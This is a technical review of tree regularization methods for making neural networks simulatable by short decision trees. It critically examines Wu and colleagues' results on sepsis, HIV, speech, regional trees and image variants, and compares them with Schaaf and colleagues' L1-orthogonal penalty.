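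The comparison with smaller networks is less favorable to tree regularization. Without any penalty, the 25-unit GRU has nearly the same path length as the 100-unit GRU at λ = 70, and its AUC is 0.009 to 0.022 higher on all five outcomes. The 5-unit GRU has shorter paths and higher AUCs on all five outcomes than the 100-unit GRU at either λ = 300 or λ = 2,000. No tree-regularized GRU in the sepsis table matches the plain 25-unit GRU on any outcome, although Wu and colleagues comment that larger models with regularization tended to perform best. The 100-unit GRU seems too large for this dataset, so part of the penalty's effect is to undo overfitting that a smaller network avoids.

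Shrinking the network eventually stops helping. A single-unit GRU has a path length of 31.8, but its AUC for ventilation is 0.476, which is worse than chance. Adding a tree penalty to a 5- or 25-unit GRU might have given the best results, but the supplement does not include that combination.

The standalone tree does worse than the GRUs with moderate penalties. At λ = 300, the GRU has a shorter path length and a higher AUC on all five outcomes (0.868 against 0.851 for ventilation). However, this compares a GRU that nobody can simulate with a tree that a person could in principle follow. A like-for-like comparison would use the AUC of the distilled tree, which the table does not give.

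### HIV and speech

The HIV table in the supplement covers four of the 15 outcomes. It also gives a total path length, but not how many outcomes that total includes.

| Model | λ | Poor adherence | Mortality | Low CD4 count | Therapy success | Total path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | – | 0.688 | 0.703 | 0.574 | 0.609 | 38.9 |
| Standalone tree | – | 0.710 | 0.760 | 0.594 | 0.629 | 62.2 |
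| GRU, 75 units | 0 | 0.762 | 0.851 | 0.712 | 0.749 | 64.9 |
| GRU, 100 units | 0 | 0.734 | 0.822 | 0.698 | 0.724 | 67.2 |
| GRU, 100 units | 300 | 0.725 | 0.818 | 0.726 | 0.675 | 54.1 |
| GRU, 100 units | 2,000 | 0.703 | 0.817 | 0.634 | 0.663 | 49.8 |
| GRU, 100 units | 5,000 | 0.655 | 0.758 | 0.614 | 0.635 | 23.9 |
| GRU, 100 units | 7,000 | 0.617 | 0.752 | 0.574 | 0.563 | 15.3 |
| GRU, 100 units | 8,000 | 0.587 | 0.741 | 0.500 | 0.503 | 7.4 |

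Tree regularization does better on the HIV data than on sepsis. At λ = 5,000, the path length is well under half that of the standalone tree. The GRU's AUC is about the same as the tree's on mortality, slightly higher on CD4 count and therapy success, and clearly lower only on adherence. The GRU also beats logistic regression on three of the four outcomes, with shorter paths.

The same λ affects accuracy very differently from one outcome to another. At λ = 8,000 the network still predicts mortality better than logistic regression, but its predictions of CD4 count and therapy success are no better than chance. Anyone who trains one network for several outcomes may therefore have to choose a λ that is too strong for some and weaker than necessary for others.

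The path lengths in this table are noisy too. A penalty of λ = 0.01 is weak enough to have almost no effect, yet the total is 91.0, compared with 67.2 for the same network without a penalty. The drop from 67.2 to 54.1 at λ = 300 is smaller than that unexplained difference, so it may not be due to the penalty. The drop to 23.9 at λ = 5,000 is much harder to explain by chance.

On the speech data, accuracy falls gradually and then very quickly as the path length shrinks. The 75-unit GRU has an AUC of 0.962 without a penalty, at a path length of 69.0. With λ = 10 the AUC is 0.929 at a path length of 46.7, and with λ = 500 it is 0.900 at 28.4. The standalone tree reaches only 0.867 at 59.2. Between λ = 700 and λ = 800, the path length falls only from 25.1 to 22.7, but the AUC falls from 0.863 to 0.747, which is more than it lost in all the earlier reductions combined.

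Small GRUs without a penalty again do well at intermediate path lengths. One with five units reaches an AUC of 0.945 at a path length of 49.3, and one with a single unit reaches 0.917 at 42.6. The 75-unit GRU at λ = 100 has an AUC of 0.891 at 40.1. But at the shortest useful path lengths, the only alternative in the table is logistic regression, with an AUC of 0.775 at 23.5. The tree-regularized GRU at λ = 700 has a much higher AUC at nearly the same path length.

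"Without sacrificing predictive power" thus fairly describes moderate shrinking on the medical data when the comparison is with a network of the same size, but it is wrong for the smallest trees on all three datasets. The best evidence for tree regularization comes from the HIV and speech data at path lengths of about 24 to 28. There the penalized GRUs clearly lose accuracy, but on most outcomes they still match or beat standalone trees with paths more than twice as long. Hidden Markov models with 25 or more states, listed in the supplement, predict better than these GRUs on both datasets, but their paths are also at least twice as long.

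### How small the printed trees are

The path lengths in these tables, like those for the signal-and-noise task, are too large to be average numbers of tests. Wu and colleagues printed sepsis trees for λ = 2,000, with the number of patient-hours that reach each test. The 2017 supplement includes the full set of five, although its caption gives λ as 800. Adding up the patient-hours gives the following averages:

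| Outcome | Tests in the tree | Average tests per prediction | Longest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 13 | 3.1 | 6 |
| Death within 90 days | 8 | 2.3 | 4 |
| Ventilation | 7 | 1.8 | 6 |
| Median vasopressor dose | 4 | 1.2 | 4 |
| Maximum vasopressor dose | 4 | 1.2 | 4 |

The averages add up to 9.6 tests, but the results table gives a total of 48.2 for λ = 2,000 and 54.2 for λ = 300. Even the longest paths add up to only 24. The speech data show the same mismatch. The printed tree for λ = 500 has 25 tests, and a prediction takes about 4.4 of them on average and at most seven, but the results table gives a path length of 28.4. Wu and colleagues do not explain the difference.

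At λ = 2,000, a doctor can already follow the ventilation tree by answering fewer than two questions on average. The stronger penalties that ruin the GRU's predictions only shorten trees that people could already use, so the loss of accuracy that matters in practice is the one at around λ = 2,000. There, AUC is lower than that of the 100-unit GRU without a penalty by 0.045 for ventilation, 0.036 for the median vasopressor dose and 0.01 for death in hospital. Compared with the plain 25-unit GRU, it is lower by 0.057, 0.050 and 0.035.

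A person who uses the tree instead of the network may lose more than this, because the two disagree on 7% to 19% of test examples, depending on the sepsis outcome.

### The GRU-HMM hybrid

In the hybrid, a hidden Markov model (HMM) makes the basic prediction and a GRU corrects its errors. The two train jointly but have separate weights, and the tree penalty applies only to the GRU. The penalty is meant to make the GRU correct the HMM only where a simple rule is enough.

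For sepsis, Wu and colleagues combined a 50-state HMM with a 50-unit GRU. The path length in this table is again the total for five outcomes, and for the hybrid it covers only the GRU's part.

| Model | λ | Death in hospital | Ventilation | Total path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMM alone, 50 states | – | 0.727 | 0.837 | 66.3 |
| Hybrid | 0 | 0.741 | 0.891 | 101.6 |
| Hybrid | 300 | 0.754 | 0.894 | 66.9 |
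| Hybrid | 4,000 | 0.743 | 0.892 | 44.9 |
| Hybrid | 7,000 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 27.8 |
| Hybrid | 9,000 | 0.713 | 0.826 | 0 |

The hybrid loses much less accuracy under strong penalties than a GRU on its own. At λ = 7,000 its AUC for ventilation is still 0.881, while that of the 100-unit GRU has fallen to 0.657. The HMM limits the loss because it keeps predicting when the penalty has stopped the GRU from contributing. At λ = 9,000 the hybrid's AUCs are slightly below those of the separately trained HMM, although the supplement describes the HMM's performance as the worst that the hybrid can do.

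The speech results follow the same pattern. The hybrid has an AUC of 0.929 at a path length of 10.1 and 0.913 at a path length of zero, while the GRU alone is close to chance at a path length of 11.1. But an HMM with 50 states reaches 0.919 alone, so the GRU's correction adds at most about 0.01 at these path lengths.

Wu and colleagues argue that the hybrid may be easier to interpret because it reaches an AUC of 0.88 on ventilation with a path length of 28, compared with 60 for the GRU alone. Those path lengths match the totals for all five outcomes, not the values for ventilation. More importantly, the 28 leaves out the HMM. A tree that imitates the 50-state HMM has a total path length of 66.3 by the same measure, but the hybrid's total includes nothing for its HMM. The comparison with 60 also favors the hybrid, because the plain 5-unit GRU reaches the same AUC with a path length of 45.4,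 and that figure covers the whole model.

Working through this HMM by hand would take even longer than working through the five-state one from the signal-and-noise task. Its 6,300 parameters include a 50-by-50 table of probabilities for moving from one state to another. Every hour, a person would need to combine the 50 old state probabilities with these 2,500 numbers and then adjust each result for how well the patient's 35 measurements fit that state. The tree for the GRU describes only the correction, so it would not give the final answer.

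A clinician could still inspect the HMM's states one at a time, which in Lipton's terms makes it more decomposable than simulatable. The hybrid is reasonable for someone who wants parts with a recognizable meaning, but its path length does not show that anyone could reproduce its predictions.

The HIV results for the hybrid are not reliable enough to use. Five of its seven AUCs for low CD4 count exactly match the sepsis table's AUCs for ventilation at the same λ, and two entries in other columns also match sepsis results exactly, which suggests a copying error.

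### What clinicians saw in the trees

Wu and colleagues showed the distilled sepsis trees to a specialist in treating sepsis to find out whether they made sense to an expert. The specialist said the trees helped in understanding what the models might be doing, and so in deciding whether to trust them. This was a consultation rather than a controlled study, and the paper does not describe any task in which the specialist predicted the network's output or any comparison with other kinds of explanation.

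The specialist found the ventilation tree sensible because it tests variables related to breathing: the oxygen concentration of the air the patient breathes, the breathing rate, and the carbon dioxide and oxygen in the blood. But the tree's first test is the Glasgow Coma Scale, a score for consciousness on which 15 is fully alert. That test alone determines the prediction for 67% of the patient-hours.

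The tree for death in hospital was more puzzling, because it predicted high mortality for some young patients with no organ failure and low mortality for others with organ failure. Wu and colleagues say these predictions led to hypotheses about how variables missing from the data had affected training. They argue that a simple analysis of which inputs matter could not have prompted such reasoning.

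The printed tree is odder than this description suggests. Its first two tests are of the patient's age and blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. The tree predicts death for a 50-year-old with a urea nitrogen of 20 and a normal platelet count, but survival for an 80-year-old with a urea nitrogen of 60.

The labels "on" and "off" are most likely swapped in the printed sepsis trees. Each node shows two counts, one for each predicted class. The first count belongs to the negative class in the trees for the artificial sequences and the speech data, but to the class labeled "on" in all five sepsis trees. Swapping the labels back makes the splits medically sensible: older patients and those with failing kidneys die more often, and patients with low consciousness are the ones on ventilators. The tree for the median vasopressor dose then predicts "yes" for 1.4%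 of patient-hours instead of 98.6%.

If the labels were reversed, the trees would predict death in hospital for 65% of patient-hours but death within 90 days for only 6%, and these figures would still be hard to reconcile.

If the labels are indeed reversed, the case both supports and weakens the argument for simulatable models. The tree made it obvious that something was wrong, whereas a list of important features would have shown age and kidney function at the top and looked reasonable. But Wu and colleagues report an explanation based on missing variables, not reversed labels. The ventilation tree's labels also seem to be reversed, since the printed version predicts no ventilation for every patient with a coma score below 14. If the specialist saw this version, the favorable verdict was about which features the tree used, not what it predicted from them.

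For HIV, clinical collaborators examined the tree for poor adherence and confirmed that its most prominent features, initial viral load and number of earlier treatments, are useful predictors. Wu and colleagues connect this to medical studies in which patients with a higher initial viral load tend to get worse faster. Such patients need several combinations of drugs, which are harder to take as prescribed. The authors hope a readable model could identify patients who would benefit from a simpler treatment, such as a single daily tablet.

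The leaf labels in this tree are also inconsistent. One leaf has 146 cases of the first class and 3,524 of the second and is labeled "off". Another has 2,279 and 9,799 and is labeled "on", even though the second class is the majority in both. A reader can see which features the tree uses but cannot tell from the figure which patients it predicts will have trouble with their medication.

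## Regional tree regularization: a separate small tree for each group of patients

An intensive-care unit treats people recovering from planned heart surgery and people whose organs are failing, and doctors do not expect the same rules to apply to both. A single distilled tree has to cover both groups, so if the network treats them differently, the tree either grows or misrepresents the network's predictions for some patients. Wu and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a fidelity of at least 0.95. In a complex enough domain, any tree that faithful may be too large to follow.

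Global tree regularization can shorten the average path while serving one group of patients poorly. Its penalty is an average over all inputs, so the network can keep a complicated rule for some patients as long as its rule for most patients is simple. It can also lower the penalty by giving everyone in a group the same prediction. A clinician who treats that group would find the model useless, even if its overall AUC and path length looked good.

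In *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) train one network but fit a separate tree in each of several regions of the input space. Experts define these regions before training starts, and one might be all patients in the cardiac surgery unit. To work out a prediction by hand, a person finds the patient's region and follows its tree.

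A regional tree applies to every patient in its region. A typical method for explaining single predictions instead fits a simple model to the network's behavior in a small neighborhood around one patient. The user cannot tell how far that neighborhood extends, so an explanation for a 60-year-old patient may not hold for a similar patient who is 62.

Wu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two-dimensional points whose true class boundary changes abruptly at x = 0.4. With the global penalty, the network did not learn this change. When they made the regions tiny, to imitate explanations of single predictions, the rule around each point was simple but the overall boundary was complicated. With two regions divided at x = 0.4, the network learned the expected boundary, but experts can rarely guarantee that the regions they choose for real data will match the true change exactly.

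### Why adding up the regions fails

The simplest regional penalty adds up the average path length Ωᵣ of every region r:

Ω_sum = Σᵣ Ωᵣ

If the regions contain equal numbers of patients, this is essentially the global penalty for a tree whose first split is by region. Wu and colleagues call it a failed attempt because it oversimplifies small or simple regions while leaving others complex. They tested it on an artificial task with one simple region and one complex region, and in both runs they show, the network gave a single answer throughout one of the regions.

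Training can oversimplify the trees of small regions because the penalty weights every region equally, while the prediction loss is summed over patients. Suppose one region has 10,000 patients, another has 200, and λ is 100. Replacing a two-test tree with a constant answer lowers the penalty by 200 in either region. If the change raises the prediction loss by 0.3 per patient, the loss rises by 3,000 in the large region but only 60 in the small one. Training therefore keeps the tests in the large region and drops them in the small one.

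### The maximum and sparsemax

To protect simple regions, Wu and colleagues penalize only the region with the longest average path:

Ω_max = maxᵣ Ωᵣ

If three regions have path lengths of 5.0, 4.6 and 2.0, the penalty is 5.0. Flattening the third region would not lower the penalty, so the penalty does not encourage it. This penalty is the L-infinity norm, which here is the largest path length. The papers call it an "L0 norm", but the L0 norm counts the non-zero entries in a list, which would give 3 here.

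The maximum protected the simple regions but made training slow. On four public datasets, networks needed around 900 epochs before their path length and accuracy settled, nine times as many as with other penalties. Wu and colleagues believe this happened because the penalty kept switching between regions. Training simplifies the most complex region until another becomes more complex. The penalty then applies to that region, and the first grows complex again because that improves its predictions. They also tried softmax, the usual smooth substitute for a maximum, but it gives every region some weight, so it oversimplified the simple regions as the sum had.

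Their solution is sparsemax, a function that gives weight only to the largest few entries in a list. It subtracts the same threshold τ from every path length and replaces negative results with zero:

pᵣ = max(Ωᵣ − τ, 0)

The threshold τ is the value that makes the weights pᵣ add up to 1. For path lengths of 5.0, 4.6 and 2.0, giving all three regions weight would require τ = (11.6 − 1)/3 ≈ 3.53. That is more than 2.0, so the third region gets no weight. For the remaining two, τ = (9.6 − 1)/2 = 4.3, and the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.

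No weight can exceed 1, so τ is never more than one test below the longest average path. Any region whose average path is at least one test shorter than the longest therefore has a weight of zero. Regions whose average paths are closer to the longest share the penalty, so training can simplify several complex regions at once instead of alternating between them.

The algorithm in the 2019 paper ends by returning the weights. The natural way to turn them into a penalty is a weighted sum, here 0.7 × 5.0 + 0.3 × 4.6 = 4.88, which is close to the maximum of 5.0. An illustration in the 2021 paper fits this reading, because regions with zero weight contribute nothing to the objective. The weights also change with the path lengths. If the gradient calculation includes this change, the gradients with respect to the two regions' path lengths are 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 0.7 and 0.3, which is closer to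 the gradient of the plain maximum.

Sparsemax took about as many epochs as the other penalties and reached nearly the same accuracy and path length as the maximum in every experiment. The label "L0" meant the maximum in the 2019 paper, where sparsemax had its own label, but Wu and colleagues used it for the sparsemax version in 2021.

### Making several surrogates reliable

Wu and colleagues had already found that a single surrogate was very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. Regional regularization needs a surrogate for every region. Each one estimates the path length of a tree fitted to fewer patients, and a small change in the network can greatly change that tree.

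Wu and colleagues made three changes to the procedure, the most important of which concerns the extra training pairs. These pairs originally came from random weights and separate training runs, which turned out to add more noise than signal. They now come from random mixtures of the network's recent weights. A mixture might take 20% of one recent set, 50% of another and 30% of a third. Wu and colleagues add between 100 and 1,000 such mixtures and compute the true path length for each. The mixtures stay in the area where the network is training, but a random mixture of dozens of sets usually lies close to their average, so it gives more information about the weights the network has already had than about those it will have next.

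Wu and colleagues also fix the random seed of the tree-fitting algorithm. They say that the scikit-learn version of CART considers a random sample of the features at each split, so the same network can produce trees with different path lengths on different runs. A surrogate cannot predict these differences from the network's weights. Since a fixed seed may favor certain features, they suggest averaging the path length over a fixed set of seeds instead.

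The last change is pruning, which removes branches that lengthen paths without changing any prediction. Wu and colleagues list pruning as an innovation and say it makes the results dramatically more stable, although their original method already pruned its trees.

They measured the first two changes by comparing the surrogates' estimates with the true path lengths over five runs of 500 epochs:

| Training procedure | Average squared error | Largest squared error |
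|---|---|---|
| Without mixtures of recent weights | 0.069 | 0.987 |
| With mixtures | 0.015 | 0.298 |
| Random seed varies | 0.116 | 1.731 |
| Random seed fixed | 0.024 | 0.371 |

Each change cut the average squared error by almost four-fifths. The typical error, measured as the square root of that average, fell from about a quarter of a test to an eighth with the mixtures, and from about a third to a sixth with the fixed seed. The largest errors matter more for sparsemax. With a varying seed, the worst estimate was off by about 1.3 tests, enough to shift the whole penalty to the wrong region.

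Wu and colleagues also tested the effect of removing these changes on an artificial task with 25 regions. Without the mixtures, the surrogates had too few examples to learn from, and the network's boundary looked like one trained without the penalty. Without pruning and fixed seeds, the network learned a strangely shaped boundary and predicted poorly. With all three changes, the boundary was accurate and simple in each region.

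### Whether repeated runs give the same tree

A doctor reading a distilled tree would want to know whether retraining the network would produce a similar one. Wu and colleagues have given conflicting accounts of this. They describe the trees from strong global penalties as stable, and report that on the signal-and-noise task 7 of 10 runs with different starting weights gave trees with exactly the same structure. But in 2019 they wrote that repeated runs of global tree regularization often found different solutions, "making tree regularization unreliable". In 2021 they repeated the seven-in-ten result and applied the complaint about reliability only to the regional version.

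The ten printed trees are also less alike than Wu and colleagues suggest. Seven runs gave the three-test tree that checks x[0], x[3] and x[4]. Two more gave the same tree with extra tests on x[8] and x[9], which are noise features. The remaining tree starts with x[13], another noise feature, and never tests x[0] or x[4], though Wu and colleagues describe it as similar too. It predicts "yes" for 99 of the 5,000 steps, compared with 587 for the most common tree. The λ for this experiment is 1,000 in the figure's caption and 7,000 in the text.

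One run in ten thus led to a substantially different rule on an artificial task with only 14 binary features. With a very weak penalty of λ = 0.01, the trees varied widely in size and shape. The seven-in-ten figure applies to the global penalty, so it is weak evidence about regional trees for patient data, where each tree depends on fewer cases. Anyone who relies on a distilled tree should train the network several times and compare the resulting trees.

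### Five rectangles

The clearest numerical comparison of the penalties comes from an artificial task. Wu and colleagues built a true boundary from five rectangles, each shifted up or down, and used five regions. They trained on only 250 points with noisy labels and tested on 5,000. The path lengths below are averaged over the five regions.

| Penalty | λ | Test accuracy | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
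| None | – | 0.830 | 17.9 |
| L2 | 0.001 | 0.855 | 16.1 |
| Global tree | 1 | 0.845 | 6.3 |
| Regional, sum | 0.1 | 0.917 | 10.1 |
| Regional, maximum | 0.1 | 0.929 | 8.1 |
| Regional, sparsemax | 0.1 | 0.931 | 8.2 |

The global penalty gave the shortest paths, but under strong regularization the network's boundary became a single straight edge that ignored the rectangles. Sparsemax raised accuracy from 0.845 to 0.931 but required about two more tests per prediction. The sum did worse than sparsemax on both accuracy and path length, as expected if it oversimplifies some regions and leaves others complex. The difference between the maximum and sparsemax is too small to be meaningful.

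Much of the regional penalties' advantage probably comes from being given the locations of the rectangles. That is fair if an expert really has this knowledge, but it would help other methods too. The table omits the obvious comparison, a standalone tree for each region. A tree needs at most four tests to describe a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, so an average of 8.2 tests is still at least twice what the true rule requires.

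### Four public datasets

Wu and colleagues then returned to the public data on bank marketing, gamma rays, incomes and wine quality. They trained six-layer feedforward networks, which treat each input separately, and ran each penalty three times at every value of λ. They compared all the models, including those trained with the global penalty, by the average path length of separate trees for each region, because a global tree usually has longer paths than one region needs.

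The plots show F1 scores against path length, and the regional penalty did better than the global one in the following ranges:

| Dataset | Examples | Path lengths where regional trees did better |
|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 45,211 | 3–6 |
| Gamma rays | 19,020 | 4–7 |
| Income | 48,842 | 5–8 |
| Wine quality | 4,898 | 3–4 |

With L2 or global tree penalties, a slightly larger λ often made the network predict "no" for everyone, which gives an F1 score of 0. Regional penalties produced many models of intermediate complexity. Wu and colleagues also gave the global method the region number as an extra input, but this improved neither its predictions nor its path lengths, so the benefit comes from penalizing the regions separately. At very high λ, the regional networks did about as well as standalone trees fitted to each region. On the bank data, every method had F1 scores of about 0.2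 or less, so none of those models would be of much use.

Wu and colleagues stress that regions must correspond to categories people understand, but in these experiments they formed the regions with k-means clustering, an algorithm that grouped the examples around five central points. A person would not recognize these regions. To find out which tree applies to a bank customer, a person would have to compare the customer's 17 features with all five centers. That takes far more arithmetic than the three to six tests in the tree itself, and the path length does not include it.

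### Critical care

The medical tests used regions that doctors had suggested. Their feedforward networks took only a patient's current measurements as input, whereas the earlier tests on sepsis and HIV used recurrent networks. A tree can more easily match a network without memory, so these results do not show that regional trees would work as well for recurrent networks.

For critical care, the network predicted which of four treatments a patient was receiving: vasopressors, sedation, mechanical ventilation or renal therapy (support for failing kidneys). Wu and colleagues tried two ways of dividing the patients. The first used the SOFA score, which measures how badly a patient's organs are working, to separate patients within one standard deviation of the mean from those above that range and those below it. The second used five care units: medical, surgical, trauma surgical, cardiac and cardiac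 surgical.

For every treatment and both sets of regions, the regional penalty had a clearly higher AUC than the alternatives over some range of path lengths. The global penalty often produced models about as complex as those with no penalty. For sedation and ventilation by care unit, it led to both long paths and low accuracy.

The printed trees are very short. For patients with low SOFA scores, the tree for ventilation works as follows:

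1. If the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes is at most 0.398, predict no ventilation. This settles 4,523 of 8,676 cases.
2. Otherwise, if the oxygen saturation of the blood is at most 97.76%, predict no ventilation. This settles another 2,296.
3. Otherwise, predict ventilation if the fraction of oxygen in the air is at most 0.402, and no ventilation if it is higher.

The average is 1.7 tests. The last answer is close to chance, because the 960 cases that reach it split 491 to 469. For patients with high SOFA scores, the tree uses a single test, predicting ventilation if the Glasgow Coma Scale score is 12 or lower and no ventilation if it is higher. This fits all 11,903 cases. The earlier ventilation tree gave the opposite answer for patients with low coma scores, which supports the suspicion that the earlier labels were reversed.

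Some of these rules are nearly circular, because the network detects treatments that patients are already receiving, and those treatments change the measurements. For example, sedation lowers the coma score, and the tree for sedation in patients with high SOFA scores tests the coma score first. Such a rule can be accurate and easy to follow without helping a doctor decide whom to sedate. The SOFA score also includes points for vasopressor treatment and breathing support, so a patient's region already partly indicates whether they are receiving those treatments.

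Wu and colleagues showed nine of the trees to an intensive-care specialist. The specialist found that the regions matched how doctors group patients, including a group unlikely to need any treatment, and confirmed that the coma score should be a key factor in ventilation. The vasopressor trees also made sense, because they picked out cases where doctors would probably use these drugs instead of alternatives such as fluids.

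The specialist also asked for oxygen to be tested nearer the top of a tree, to make its effect on ventilation clearer. Tree regularization offers no direct way to do this, because CART determines the order of the tests. Because the trees for sedation and ventilation were similar, the specialist also suggested new regions based on both SOFA score and ventilation status. These could make the sedation trees more informative, but they could not help with predicting ventilation, since everyone in a region would have the same ventilation status.

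These comments show that a doctor could read the trees closely enough to criticize them. As with the earlier consultation on sepsis, Wu and colleagues do not describe testing whether the doctor could predict the network's output.

### HIV

For HIV, the regions were four ranges of the patient's CD4 count at the start of treatment: below 200 cells per cubic millimeter, 200 to 300, 300 to 500, and above 500. A lower count means a weaker immune system. The regional penalty again gave higher AUCs than the other methods over some range of path lengths for each plotted outcome. But every method predicted the onset of AIDS poorly, with an AUC below about 0.6.

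An HIV specialist went through the mortality trees and confirmed the relationship they showed between the amount of virus in the blood and the risk of death. The specialist also noticed that the trees for patients with weaker immune systems contain more drugs. In the three printed trees, one drug appears for high immunity, two for middle and three for low. This agrees with medical practice, because patients with more severe infections need more aggressive drug combinations to overcome resistance.

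Wu and colleagues also showed this specialist two trees for a high-risk region, one distilled from the regional network and one fitted directly to the patients in that region. The specialist preferred the distilled tree because its tests included more genetic information about the virus that could help explain drug resistance. This is evidence on whether training a network leads to better trees than fitting them directly, but it is only one person's preference between two trees. The preference also concerned medical content, and such tests may make a tree more informative to a specialist but harder for anyone else to use.

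The printed HIV trees contain errors or oddities that limit what readers can learn from them. The tree for middle immunity has nine tests and ten leaves, but every leaf has the same majority class. If the tree predicts the majority class, as trees usually do, it gives all 71,289 cases the same answer, and pruning should have reduced it to a single leaf. A doctor could still use the class shares in the leaves as risk estimates, which range from about 5% to 33%, but the path-length penalty ignores these differences because it uses rounded predictions.

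The tree for high immunity also covers 71,289 cases, and one of its leaves has the same counts, 3,574 and 792, as a leaf in the tree for middle immunity. Two separate groups of patients are very unlikely to match so closely, so at least one of the trees probably contains copied numbers. The 2021 paper also relabels the trees for high, middle and low immunity as high, middle and low mortality. If the second class is death, as the specialist's comments suggest, the new labels reverse the true order, because the tree for low immunity has by far the largest share of deaths.

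As in the earlier experiments, the path lengths in the plots do not match the printed trees. The three mortality trees average between 3.1 and 3.4 tests per prediction, but the path-length axis of the mortality plot runs from about 10 to 22.

### Running time

Regional penalties add little time to an ordinary training epoch. On the critical care data, Wu and colleagues measured 6.6 seconds per epoch with five regions and 5.9 with the global penalty. Retraining took 39.9 seconds for five surrogates and 21.4 for one, so each additional region adds between four and five seconds to every retraining.

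The total depends mainly on how often retraining happens. On the public datasets, Wu and colleagues retrained after every 50 gradient steps. The income data have 48,842 examples, so with batches of 128, an epoch takes about 380 steps and includes seven retrainings. If each retraining took as long as it did for critical care, it would add more than four minutes to each of the hundreds of epochs in a full training run, which otherwise take seconds each.

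Wu and colleagues say the method takes little computation and suggest ways to make it faster, such as training the surrogates in parallel or retraining only some of them each time. But a surrogate's estimates become outdated when it isn't retrained, and they had found that regional trees change so quickly that the surrogates need frequent retraining.

### Who chooses the regions, and what can go wrong

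In both medical applications, experts contributed their knowledge to the model by choosing the regions. Wu and colleagues describe their method of obtaining this knowledge as relatively simple, and suggest that future work could alternate between training a network and asking experts to revise the regions. Such a revision might begin with a request for new regions, like the one the intensive-care specialist made.

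Poorly chosen regions make the trees longer or more repetitive. If the rules for a disease change at age 65 but the regions divide patients by hospital ward, every ward's tree has to include its own test for age. Anyone checking the whole model then has to read several versions of the same rule. Even well-chosen regions can require many trees. Four treatments in five care units require 20, and 15 HIV outcomes in four immune groups require 60. The average decision path can still be short in every tree. In Lipton's terms, regional trees reduce the work needed for one prediction but increase the size of the whole model.

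Regional trees can also mislead doctors about patients near the boundary between two groups. If a patient's SOFA score rises slightly, the patient may move from the middle group to the high one, where a tree with different tests applies. The network's prediction may hardly have changed, but a doctor who saw the new explanation could mistake it for a real change in the patient's condition.

Very small regions can escape the penalty altogether. On three of the public datasets, Wu and colleagues required each leaf to hold at least 100 examples, so CART cannot split a region with fewer than 200. The tree for such a region is a single leaf with a path length of zero, no matter how complicated the network's behavior is there, and sparsemax gives the region no weight. The user sees the simplest possible tree for that group, but it reveals the least about the network's behavior.

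When a region is just large enough to split and its patients need complicated rules, training may make their predictions less accurate to shorten the region's tree. This can happen because sparsemax puts most of the penalty on the region with the longest paths, while errors on a few hundred patients add little to the total loss. The pressure to shorten the tree stops once other regions have longer paths. Average AUC would barely change, so anyone using the method for a rare group of patients should check accuracy and fidelity separately in each region.

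## Variants of the penalty: images, direct weight penalties and larger networks

Most of the trees so far test quantities that doctors already use, such as age or blood pressure. An image classifier's inputs are pixels, and a test such as "pixel 412 is darker than 0.3" means almost nothing to a person, so a short tree of pixel tests would not make the classifier easier to follow.

### Images and box brightness

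In 2021 Wu and colleagues dealt with this problem by giving the tree different inputs from those the network receives. They used two standard sets of grayscale images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (items of clothing), each with ten classes. The network takes the raw pixels of an image resized to 32 by 32. For the tree, they divide the same image into grids of 2 by 2 boxes, 4 by 4, 8 by 8 and so on, and compute the average brightness of each box. The first four grids give 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 numbers. The tree predicts the network's labels from these numbers alone, and its average path length is the penalty, as before.

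Without a penalty, the network was more than 10% more accurate than a standalone tree on both datasets. As λ rose, the tree-regularized network's accuracy fell toward that of the standalone tree. At short and medium path lengths, the regularized network was more accurate than any of the alternatives, most clearly on FashionMNIST. L1 and L2 penalties had little effect until λ reached a critical value, where the network's accuracy fell to chance. Wu and colleagues give these results only as plots, so the exact gain is hard to state.

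People probably cannot apply a test on box brightness by eye. They can see whether a quarter of an image is mostly dark, but an exact threshold requires arithmetic. A box in the 4-by-4 grid contains 64 pixels, which a person would have to average to carry out a test that adds only one to the path length. A box in the 16-by-16 grid has only four pixels, but it means little more than a single pixel does. Averaging also discards shape, since a vertical stroke and a horizontal one can make a box equally bright. Wu and colleagues call the boxes interpretable only when they are large enough, and describe the experiment as a first step.

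Wu and colleagues also drew the boxes the tree tested on top of sample images. Stronger penalties left fewer boxes, often on curves or parts of a garment, and sometimes on blank areas that help tell a 7 from a 9. The drawings seem sensible, but they omit the thresholds and the order of the tests, so nobody could work out a prediction from them. By the authors' own distinction, the drawings are explanations but do not allow simulation.

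The surrogate is again far larger than the target network. Its first layer alone has about 19 million weights, while the whole target network has about 149,000.

### Penalties that need no surrogate

Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019), in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, replaced the path length with a formula that depends directly on the weights:

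Ω(W) = λ₁ Σₗ ‖Wₗ‖₁ + λₒ Σₗ ‖WₗᵀWₗ − I‖₁

Wₗ is the table of weights leading into layer l, with one column for each unit, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The first term is the ordinary L1 penalty. It pushes each unit toward using a single input, so that the unit's boundary runs parallel to an axis, like a test in a decision tree. The second term is zero when every column has length 1 and the columns are at right angles to each other, so it discourages units from duplicating each other.

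Suppose two units receive two features with weights (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The columns have length 1, but their dot product is 0.6. This value appears twice in the matrix WᵀW, so the second term is 1.2. Changing the second unit's weights to (0, 1) lowers the second term to zero and the L1 term from 2.4 to 2. Each unit then depends on one feature. This argument applies most directly to the first layer, because later layers combine the outputs of hidden units rather than features.

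Schaaf and colleagues tested the penalty on eight datasets with 150 to 100,000 examples each. On five of them, they could not get tree regularization to shorten the paths as λ rose, so they could compare the two methods only on the other three. The table shows fidelity and training time for those three.

| Dataset | Fidelity, L1-orthogonal | Fidelity, tree penalty | Fidelity, no penalty | Time, L1-orthogonal | Time, tree penalty |
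|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parabola | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 42.7 s | 2,841.6 s |
| Iris flowers | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.6 s | 17.8 s |
| Breast cancer | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 6.4 s | 471.5 s |

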